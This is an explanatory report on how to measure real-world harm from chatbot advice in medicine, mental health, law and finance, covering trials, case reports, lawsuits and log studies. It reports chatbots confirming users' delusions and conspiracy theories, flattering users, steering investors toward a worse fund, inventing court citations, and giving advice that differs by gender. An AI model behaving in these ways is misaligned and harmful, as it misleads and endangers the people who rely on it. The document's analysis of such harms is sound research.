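Google's medical chatbot AMIE interviews patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 patients at a Boston clinic who were due to see a doctor within five days. A physician watched every conversation live and had to stop it if the patient seemed likely to harm themselves or others, became very distressed by the AI, or asked to stop, or if the physician saw a potential for clinical harm. No conversation had to be stopped.

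If each conversation has a probability p of needing a stop, the chance of seeing no stops in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. With 100 conversations, the limit is about 3%, so about one such study in 20 would see no stops even if the system needed stopping in 3% of conversations.

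The 3% limit slightly favors AMIE because it combines results from two models. The team switched to a faster underlying model after 50 conversations because responses were slow, so each model was tested with only 50 people, and the limit for each is about 6%. These limits apply only to patients like those in the study, which excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care.

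A safety stop, much like a flag, is a physician's judgement during a conversation, not an injury. The supervisors did speak up three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct a date. They also had instructions to correct any mistakes with the patient straight after the chat. This was right for the patients, but it meant the study could not show what would have happened if mistakes had gone uncorrected.

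The rule of three also applies to an early audit of AI Consult. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's own staff checked 100 cases from the first version of the tool and found no unsafe outputs. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu and several of the same colleagues report a later physician review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the clinician's final notes. If the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 cases was about 1 in 3,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the clean audit. The two sets of reviewers probably judged harm by different standards, though the tool or the way clinicians used it may also have changed.

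### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 1 person in 1,000 would be injured under usual care, and a chatbot raises this to 2 in 1,000. In a trial with 1,000 people per group, the expected number of injuries is one in the usual-care group and two in the chatbot group. But in about two out of five such trials, the chatbot group would, by chance, have no more injuries than the usual-care group.

Researchers usually want a power of at least 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the approximate number of people needed is:

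people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the injury rates in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the formula gives about 23,500 people per group, or 47,000 in all. If the injury were a tenth as common in both groups, the trial would need about ten times as many people.

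Trials that randomise clinicians need even more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes and each additional one provides less new information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying their sample size by 1.5, which would raise 47,000 to about 70,000. Outside academics calculated that the team's trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospitalisations and deaths, and the team decided not to extend it.

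General-purpose chatbots are harder to test because only a few of their answers are dangerous. In the invented example of a million answers, the flagged ones caused 60 injuries. If everyone in a trial already had a 1.5% risk of injury, the trial would need about 65 million people in each group to detect 60 extra injuries per million. It would need far fewer if it enrolled people who are likely to receive dangerous advice and be hurt by it, such as patients with new methotrexate prescriptions, but its results would apply only to people like them.

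### Therabot's two counts

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, on 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 had access for four weeks, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), while the other 104 waited for access. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group.

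Staff monitoring Therabot's responses kept two separate counts. They stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns about a participant, such as an expression of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response, such as medical advice. Only the corrections describe Therabot's output, so reporting "28 safety incidents" would wrongly suggest that it had made 28 mistakes.

Each count also needs its own denominator. Participants who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages, or roughly 26,000 in all, so staff made about one correction for every 2,000 messages. For the 15 interventions, the better denominator is the 106 people who had access. People with depression often have suicidal thoughts, so these interventions do not show that Therabot made anyone suicidal. Comparison with the control group can't show whether it did, because staff had no chatbot conversations to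 read from that group and could have missed similar thoughts.

*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, which describes a trial of another chatbot, reports that the Therabot trial noted no adverse events. If this is accurate, an expression of suicidal thoughts that required staff to step in was not counted as an adverse event. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of studies of such chatbots, found that none of the studies explicitly defined an adverse event and only two reported a formal process for monitoring them. A low number of adverse events in these studies may partly reflect limited monitoring.

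Automated alerts should also be separated from demonstrated harm. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a pilot study of another generative chatbot in which 8% of participants triggered a safety alert. Staff reviewed all the alerts within two hours and found that none met the study's criteria for contacting the participant.

### Advice that researchers cannot assign

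No responsible ethics committee would allow a trial that gave half its participants a dangerous answer, although this would be the most direct way to measure the harm. Researchers may randomise patients only when experts are unsure which group will do better. Experts already know, for example, that patients prescribed weekly methotrexate should not take it every day.

Researchers can randomise access to a system they expect to help overall, but they must protect participants from its known faults. AMIE's supervisors could interrupt, Therabot's staff contacted participants after inappropriate responses, and the UK trial of personal advice replaced harmful messages before participants saw them. Such trials measure the injury rate of the system with its safeguards, which may be much lower than the rate among people who use a similar chatbot at home unsupervised.

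Penda's silent logging could partly solve this problem. After a trial, experts could read the tool's first response in every visit, without knowing whether the clinician had seen it, and identify the harmful ones. Researchers could then compare patients whose clinicians saw harmful advice with those for whom it was only logged. Later responses would be less useful because they depend on how the clinician reacted to earlier ones. If 7.8% of first responses were harmful, a trial the size of the Kenyan one would have about 370 such patients per group, far too few to compare deaths.

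Silent logging has its own ethical problem, because the log may contain advice that could have helped a patient. The clinician who saw the young adult with chest pain was not shown the red alerts. Withholding them was defensible while nobody knew whether the tool did more good than harm, but it becomes harder to justify as evidence of benefit grows.

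## Tracing harm after it has happened

Researchers can start with someone who is already hurt and work backwards, since they can't give people dangerous advice to see who gets hurt. In the methotrexate example, a hospital doctor who found the low white cell count would ask the patient how she had been taking her tablets, and she might show the doctor the chatbot's answer on her phone. So far, this kind of evidence has come from case reports, psychiatric notes, lawsuits and chatbot conversation logs.

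### A man who replaced his salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, so the hospital held him involuntarily and gave him risperidone, an antipsychotic.

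A blood test seemed to show far too much chloride. Bromide can distort that test, and a more specific one found 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, over 200 times the top of the normal range. Once the man had improved, he said he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and had decided to eliminate chloride from his diet as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he had spent three months using sodium bromide bought online. He recovered over three weeks in hospital and was still well, without risperidone, two weeks after he left.

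The evidence about ChatGPT's answer is much weaker. The doctors never saw the conversation. They worked out from the dates that the patient had probably used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and they say they will never know for certain what it told him. By his account, he read that bromide can replace chloride, which the doctors think was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. ChatGPT may therefore have given a correct answer about chemistry that he then applied to his food.

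The doctors also asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, and its reply included bromide. ChatGPT said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account more believable. But the doctors report only one such reply, which they got without his earlier messages, so ChatGPT could still have warned him. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, when asked about the case, pointed to the company's terms, which say its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, but this doesn't establish what ChatGPT told the man.

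The doctors in this case did not have the AI system's answer to the patient, so nobody can say whether a rater would have flagged it. Studies of flagged outputs usually have the answers but don't involve patients.

### How drug-safety bodies grade causation

Drug regulators have a similar problem whenever someone falls ill after taking a medicine. Many use a scale from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden. A reviewer puts each case into one of six categories. Four grade how likely it is that the medicine caused the illness: certain, probable, possible and unlikely. The other two are "conditional", for cases where the reviewer needs more data and may still get them, and "unassessable", for cases where the information is insufficient or contradictory and nobody can add to it.

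To choose a category, the reviewer asks whether the illness followed the drug at a plausible interval, whether another disease or drug could explain it, and whether the patient improved after stopping. For a case to be "certain", the illness must also be a specific, recognised effect of the drug and, if necessary, must have returned when the patient took the drug again. A case is "probable" if the timing is reasonable, the patient improved after stopping and other explanations are unlikely. If the timing is reasonable but another disease or drug could also explain the illness, the case is only "possible".

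The bromide case involves two causal claims, that bromide made the man ill and that ChatGPT's answer led him to take it. The WHO-UMC scale was made for claims like the first, but its questions are also useful for the second.

| WHO-UMC question | Bromide caused the illness | ChatGPT's answer led him to take bromide |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible timing? | Yes, he fell ill during three months of use | Yes by his account, but there is no log |
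| Other explanations? | Unlikely, though he also had vitamin deficiencies | Plausible, since he had already decided to give up chloride |
| Improvement after stopping? | Yes, though he also took risperidone | No equivalent, since he already had the idea |
| Specific, recognised effect? | Yes, with a blood level to confirm it | No, though the doctors got a similar answer |
| Return on re-exposure? | Not tried, and not necessary | Not tried |

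The first claim is at least "probable", and a reviewer could reasonably call it "certain". The second is "possible" if the reviewer trusts the man's memory, but "unassessable" if the reviewer needs to see the answer. ChatGPT's advice poisoned him only if both claims are true, so that conclusion should be graded no higher than the second claim.

The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, scores this kind of judgement using ten questions. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Bromide gets two points because the illness came after he started taking it and two because no other cause was likely. It gets one point each for earlier conclusive reports of bromism, his improvement, the toxic level in his blood and the objective confirmation of his illness. The total is 8, one short of "definite". Most of the remaining points would require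 giving him bromide again, or a placebo, to see whether the symptoms came back. The scale is poorly suited to judging ChatGPT's answer, because several of the questions, such as the one about blood levels, have no counterpart for advice.

Other cases have more competing explanations. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors in a patient's deterioration, but not the primary cause of the psychosis. Under the WHO-UMC scale, a claim that the chatbot caused the psychosis would be "possible" at best, because the substances could have caused it.

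### Psychiatric notes in Denmark

Doctors publish case reports about patients they find unusual, so a collection of them gives little idea of what is typical. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group at Aarhus University searched more systematically, using the electronic records of 53,974 people who had been in contact with psychiatric services in one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. The group searched 10.7 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten ChatGPT-generated misspellings or variants of each.

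The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read them independently and discussed their disagreements. They concluded that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with potentially harmful consequences of chatbot use. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidality or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to have used chatbots constructively, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

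In the rating studies, "potentially harmful" meant that nobody had seen an injury. These 38 patients were real people who were ill, and "potentially" means that the chatbot may have contributed to their illness. In safety terms, the cases are adverse events of unknown cause.

The criteria for a case were also broad, covering patients who had delusions about a chatbot and patients who had asked one about suicide methods. A person who asks about suicide methods is probably already in danger, and the chatbot may have refused to answer. A person with a delusion about ChatGPT might otherwise have had one about something else, such as the television. Such cases can count as potential harm from chatbot use even if the chatbot never gave bad advice.

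The 38 cases can't be turned into a reliable rate because both of the obvious denominators are flawed. The cases make up 0.07% of the 53,974 patients, but many of those patients may never have used a chatbot, and others may have used one without telling anybody. They make up 30% of the 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot, but psychiatrists are more likely to record chatbot use that seems to be causing trouble. The researchers warn that their results do not give an incidence.

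They also say that the notes are not evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot. The symptoms could even have come first, since someone who is becoming manic may stay up all night talking to ChatGPT. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, reaches a similar conclusion about reports of "AI-associated psychosis", in which symptoms began or worsened while someone was using a chatbot. It considers the reports useful for suggesting mechanisms, such as a chatbot flattering a user's delusions, but says they cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

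This caution can disappear when others retell a study. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) is an entry in the organisation's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary. It describes "a study of 54,000 Danish mental health patients" and states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides. The first phrase could make a reader think that 54,000 patients had used chatbots. The second makes an adverse event of unknown cause fit the OECD's own definition of an incident, which requires that an AI system led to actual harm. The page does carry a notice that its contents are not the OECD's official views.

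### Allegations, settlements and rulings

A lawsuit can produce evidence that the doctors in the bromide case lacked, because a court can order a company to hand over the conversation. But most of what the public knows about these lawsuits comes from complaints, which set out what the plaintiffs say happened.

Several complaints concern medical advice. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* describes a family that blames the chatbot's advice for a fatal overdose. In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued over a schedule they say ChatGPT designed for tapering off her anti-seizure medicine (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly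 Tied To ChatGPT*). The complaint says she went from 400 mg of lamotrigine a day to none. No court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

If the log in that case contains the schedule, it would prove what ChatGPT advised, and pharmacy records or leftover tablets might show that she followed it. A court would still have to decide whether stopping the medicine caused her death, since people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even while taking their medicine. It would also have to consider whether she would have stopped without ChatGPT's help.

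Other complaints concern suicide. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had become his "suicide coach". According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), this was the first suit of its kind against the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had filed 16 complaints against OpenAI in California's state courts by mid-October 2026.

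The best-known settlement involves Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle her case and several other families' cases. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Because the dismissal followed the agreement to settle, it doesn't mean that the court rejected Garcia's claims. Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so a settlement is very weak evidence about what caused a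 death.

Judges have mostly ruled on whether and how cases may go ahead. Before the settlement, the judge in the Character.AI case let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. At that stage, a judge generally assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a claim. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, because related state cases would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In August, a San Francisco judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). None of these rulings decides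 whether a chatbot injured anyone. Judges have made firmer findings about lawyers who filed chatbot-invented citations, where the faulty output is in the court's own files.

In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix describe the main charge as making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A state can generally win a case about misleading claims without proving that the product injured a particular person, so even a verdict against OpenAI might not settle whether its products caused harm.

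In a private injury case, the plaintiff must prove cause, usually to the standard of "more likely than not", and statistics alone may not be enough. In the invented example of a million answers, 240 people were injured after following dangerous advice. Assuming the advice protected nobody, 180 of them would have been injured anyway. For a plaintiff picked at random from the 240, the chance that the advice caused the injury is therefore 60 in 240, or 25%. To win, the plaintiff would need evidence about their own case, such as a message showing that they had planned to take the tablets weekly until the chatbot said otherwise.

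### Signs of harm in conversation logs

A chatbot company can read its own logs without a court order. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

The study examines "disempowerment", which the team defines as having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not truly one's own, or acting against one's values. Most of its figures are for disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. For example, a conversation has severe reality-distortion potential if Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, and moderate potential if Claude only fails to challenge a questionable belief. It has action-distortion potential if the user lets Claude make decisions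 that depend on the user's values, such as what to write to a partner.

To protect users' privacy, the team used language models to read the conversations. A small Claude model first removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest, from "none" to "severe". When it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the user had actually been disempowered, which the team calls actualised disempowerment. One sign was regret, for instance when a user had sent a message that Claude wrote and later said "it wasn't me". Another was real-world action based on a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed.

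| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality-distortion potential | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% | 720 |
| Actualised action distortion | 0.018% | 270 |
| Actualised value-judgement distortion | None detected | 0 |

Claude looked for actualised cases among conversations with moderate potential as well as severe, but the 0.076% counts only the severe ones. In principle, all 720 cases could have come from moderate conversations, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 to get 63% does not give the share of severe conversations that ended in actual distortion.

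The correct denominator for the share of conversations with signs of actualisation is the number with moderate or severe reality-distortion potential. Sharma and colleagues based part of their analysis on 7,200 such conversations. If these all came from the same 1.5 million conversations, the denominator is at least 7,200 and the share is at most about 10%.

The team considers its figures for actualised disempowerment a likely lower bound. Users who act on bad advice may never notice that anything went wrong, or may regret it without telling Claude. The team could see only single conversations, so if a user returned in a new one, the earlier advice would be missing and the case might be hard to recognise. The first filter also missed some cases, keeping only about 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

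These are good reasons to think that the study missed cases, but it may also have counted some that weren't real. An "actualised" rating is a flag from an automated grader, and nobody contacted the users to check. Suppose that Claude checked 7,200 conversations for actualised reality distortion and wrongly flagged 5% of those without it. Roughly half of the 720 cases would then be false alarms. The published 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052% doesn't allow for this, because it covers only sampling uncertainty.

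The team compared Claude's ratings with human ratings, and more than 95% were within one severity level of each other. But on a four-level scale, this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement, and the 0.076% figure depends on the distinction between them.

Cases of actualised disempowerment also vary in how much they injure the user, if they do at all. Someone who regrets a text message to a partner may have lost very little, but confronting a neighbour over an imaginary plot could lead to serious trouble. The log also doesn't show what the user would have done without Claude. In the most common pattern of reality distortion, users sought confirmation of their beliefs and built on it, so some of them might have acted on those beliefs anyway.

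### Cases without a count of users

The Claude study has a denominator, although it counts conversations rather than people. The bromide case and the lawsuits have none, and the Danish study doesn't give the number of patients who used chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of a German outpatient clinic, notes that there are few estimates of such use among patients. Surveys of the general population and of chatbot users suggest that between 25% and 50% of people use chatbots for mental health. If the same were true of the Danish patients, between 13,500 and 27,000 of them would have been users, and the 38 cases would represent between one in 355 and one in 710 users.

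Even that range would cover only cases in which a patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician thought it worth writing down, in words caught by the search. It would have missed a note that named only another chatbot, such as Gemini. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the known cases "the tip of the iceberg".

Under-reporting is severe even for medicines, which have had official reporting systems for decades. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Under-reporting could well be worse for chatbots, since few people would think of telling a doctor about harm from one, and most developers have had no duty to pass such reports on. Users may not complain to the company either. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment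 potential.

Under-reporting also makes trends hard to interpret. Danish notes about chatbots became more common over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. In conversations that Claude's users chose to rate, moderate or severe disempowerment potential seemed to increase between late 2024 and late 2025, which could reflect a change in Claude or in who was sending feedback. More lawsuits could likewise mean more injuries, or only that more families know they can sue.

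The most serious gap is the lack of a counterfactual comparison, because so many people now use chatbots that some will come to serious harm by coincidence. In late 2025, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users had the same rate and ChatGPT had no effect on it, about 1,400 of them would die by suicide in the week after using it. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, there would be 14 more deaths a week, and if it lowered the risk by 1%, 14 fewer. A list of people who died after talking to ChatGPT could look the same whether it raised or lowered the risk.

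A case-control study could provide some of the missing comparison. Hospitals would ask every patient with a first episode of psychosis how much they had used chatbots, and researchers would ask similar people who had not fallen ill the same question. The questions would have to cover the months before the first symptoms, because people may use chatbots more as they become ill. Conversation logs, shared with the patients' permission, would be more reliable than patients' memories.

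## Legal and financial advice

Harm from AI advice is easier to trace in court, where a judge often records both the mistake and its consequences. Suppose a chatbot invents a court case to support someone's argument. The citation is a flagged output if a rater or a program marks it, and a near miss if a lawyer looks it up and deletes it. If someone files it, the judge may strike the document, rule against that person or order them to pay the other side's costs.

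### Court decisions on invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from an AI system, usually invented citations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026. In an early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited many cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves.

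Many of these people lost little or nothing. In early May, Charlotin listed nine decisions dated 30 April 2026. Four were warnings, four ordered someone to explain why the court should not penalise them, and one imposed a fine of $1,500.

Other decisions in the database had more serious consequences. An Oregon appeals court struck a lawyer's brief and ordered costs of $8,044. An Iowa appeals court refused to consider issues that a self-represented litigant had not supported with valid authority. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator had relied on invented sources, so the parties lost their ruling even if neither had used AI. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective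 Character'*.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving a lawyer in October 2026. Of these, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a payment of more than $1 (median $3,000, maximum $110,204). At least 313, more than half, therefore recorded neither, though courts may have struck some of those lawyers' briefs.

A judge who orders costs because of a fake citation states the reason in the written decision, which is much firmer evidence of cause than the medical case reports provide. The evidence that an AI system produced the citation can be weaker. In 321 of the 587 entries, the database lists the tool only as "Implied", which suggests that the court inferred the use of AI.

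It is also hard to show that a fake citation lost someone their case. In a news story carried by Zeta, Charlotin says that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. Some who lose would presumably have lost anyway. The Iowa litigant may or may not have had real cases to cite in support of the argument. In the same story, New York judge Linda Kevins warned that such mistakes waste the opposing party's time and money, a loss that may not be recorded in a decision that ends in a warning.

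### What the court records miss

The database leaves out invented citations that someone caught before filing or that nobody noticed. It also leaves out most other bad legal advice. Suppose a chatbot tells a dismissed worker that she has a year to bring a claim, when the limit is three months. If she never files, no court writes a decision. If she files after ten months, the court may reject her claim as late without learning about the chatbot. Either way, she would not appear in the database, though she could lose far more than a lawyer who pays a $3,000 penalty.

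There is also no count of the people who use AI for legal work, so the 2,334 cases cannot be turned into a rate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article reporting that, in laboratory tests, AI research tools that look up legal sources before answering still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Those tests don't show how often false information ends up in filings, because nobody knows how many false answers lawyers correct first.

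For the same reason, the database can't show who makes the most mistakes. A British barrister's collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), has the same limitation. It lists 64% of its 100 entries under people representing themselves and 18% under lawyers, but Lee warns that these figures do not establish how often each group makes errors. The collection also includes suspected and disputed cases, so not all 100 are confirmed AI mistakes.

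Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376. The count for the unfinished fourth quarter was 117 when Robert reported the figures. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models. Lawyers may also be checking their citations more carefully, or judges may be tired of writing about the problem.

Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database had about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Adding the 1,390 from 2026 gives 2,102, about 230 short of the current total. Most of those 230 are probably older decisions that he added later, and the counts for the latest quarters may also grow as he adds more.

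Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". That seems fair for fake citations that come to a judge's attention, but the database gives no basis for saying the same about legal advice in general.

### Losing money compared with what?

A financial loss can be calculated precisely, but only against a stated alternative. In an invented example, a chatbot recommends an index fund, which follows a whole stock market, with fees of 0.6% a year. Another fund follows the same index for 0.1%. A woman puts $10,000 into the expensive fund and leaves it there for 30 years. If the index earns 6% a year and the fee is subtracted from that return, she ends up with:

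$10,000 × (1 + 0.06 − 0.006)³⁰ ≈ $48,440

The cheaper fund would have given her:

$10,000 × (1 + 0.06 − 0.001)³⁰ ≈ $55,830

She ends up with $7,390 less than she would have in the cheaper fund, a loss of about 13%. The extra half a percentage point in fees costs this much because she also loses the growth that each year's extra fee would have earned.

The expensive fund does worse whatever the market does:

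| Annual return of the index | Cheaper fund after 30 years | Expensive fund after 30 years | Loss from the extra fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2% | $5,290 | $4,540 | $750 |
| 3% | $23,580 | $20,370 | $3,210 |
| 6% | $55,830 | $48,440 | $7,390 |

Advice has to be judged by what was knowable when the chatbot gave it. In this case, both funds held the same investments and one cost less. The final balance does not show whether the advice was good, because it also depends on how the market performs. The woman almost quintuples her money after following bad advice if the market earns 6% a year, while someone correctly told to choose the cheaper fund loses nearly half of theirs if the market loses 2% a year.

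The $7,390 measures how much worse the advice was than the best available choice. It equals the harm to this woman only if she would otherwise have bought the cheaper fund. If she would otherwise have left her money in a savings account paying 1%, she would have ended up with $13,480. Compared with that, the chatbot's poor recommendation would have left her about $35,000 better off in a market that earned 6%.

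Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested whether a chatbot can push people into the worse of two funds. Participants in an online experiment first decided how much to invest in each period, then chose between two virtual funds that followed the same index. One fund had a lower fee on each purchase, while the other had a lower management fee, deducted at the end:

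final value = (payment − purchase fee) × (1 − management fee) × market growth

Market growth multiplies both funds equally, so for any given payment the same fund is better in every possible market. Evaluators can therefore identify a bad choice without waiting for the returns.

Compared with people who received no advice, participants were 23.6 percentage points more likely to choose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it, and 29.3 points less likely to choose it when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. The chatbot influenced participants no less when they knew it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice.

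The comparison with the group that got no advice shows that the chatbot caused these bad choices. But the researchers had told it which fund to promote, so the experiment doesn't show how often chatbots recommend bad funds in ordinary use.

### A simulated lifetime of AI advice

Most financial decisions have no option that is best in every market. Stocks usually beat a savings account over several decades, but not always, so judging advice about them requires looking at many possible futures. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) does this by simulating people who follow a chatbot's advice every year of their adult lives.

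A team from MIT and Stanford asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to a chatbot. One described their finances, one asked how much to spend and save, and one asked how to invest. Responses from 952 people passed quality checks.

The team then simulated 1,000 people who start at age 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. Each year, the program picks the messages of a survey respondent with a similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the numbers with those of the simulated person. GPT-5.2 answers in at most 200 words, and a smaller model turns the answer into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest. The program then randomly draws changes in income, employment and market returns, based on historical US data.

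Choukhmane and colleagues compared the results with what the survey respondents said they did. In every age group, more than 20% of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while virtually all the simulated people had passed that amount by age 30. A third of respondents owned no stocks, while nearly all the simulated people owned some, mostly through diversified funds.

This comparison probably makes the advice look better than it is, because the simulation leaves out expenses such as a divorce or a new roof. The study also includes a fairer test, which applies GPT-5.2's advice once to each respondent's current finances. That advice would raise the share of people who own stocks by 5 to 10 percentage points.

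The advice looked worse when the team compared it with the best plan in a standard economic model. In more than 98% of cases, it told retirees to withdraw no more than 4% of their savings a year, less than under the best plan. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half and the advice cut their spending by a similar percentage, even if they had enough savings to cut less. As with the expensive fund, advice can be worse than the best plan but better than what people would do without it.

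The study also compared the advice that different groups receive, using the same random events for each group so that luck didn't affect the comparison. Messages written by women led to about $60,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60 than messages written by men, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended holding less in stocks. Messages from people who had not used AI for financial advice led to $100,000 (5.7%) less than messages from people who had, mainly because the model recommended saving less.

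These gaps are not necessarily losses, because someone who holds fewer stocks also takes less risk and may prefer that. A separate test gives better evidence of unequal treatment. The researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. For the same message, GPT-5.2 recommended about half a percentage point less in diversified stocks with the female label than with the male one. Differences in what men and women wrote had about twice that effect.

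All these results assume that people follow the advice exactly, year after year. Choukhmane and colleagues say that they measured "the effect of following advice, not the effect of receiving advice". This caveat can get lost in summaries. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026), an article from Stanford's business school, quotes de Silva as saying that "AI seems to be nudging people in the right direction". The simulation shows the direction in which the advice would move people's savings if they followed it, but it did not track anyone's actual savings.

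The simulation also leaves out borrowing, housing and insurance. "Debt" was one of the most prominent words in people's messages, and a chatbot could give sound advice about index funds but costly advice about a loan.

### Consumer tests of financial and legal answers

Consumer groups usually rate answers without calculating what it would cost to follow them. In September 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. Its experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included warning users to seek professional advice. Overall scores ranged from 55 for Meta AI to 71 for Perplexity. An accurate answer could lose marks for being unclear, so ChatGPT's score of 64 does not mean that 36% of its answers were wrong.

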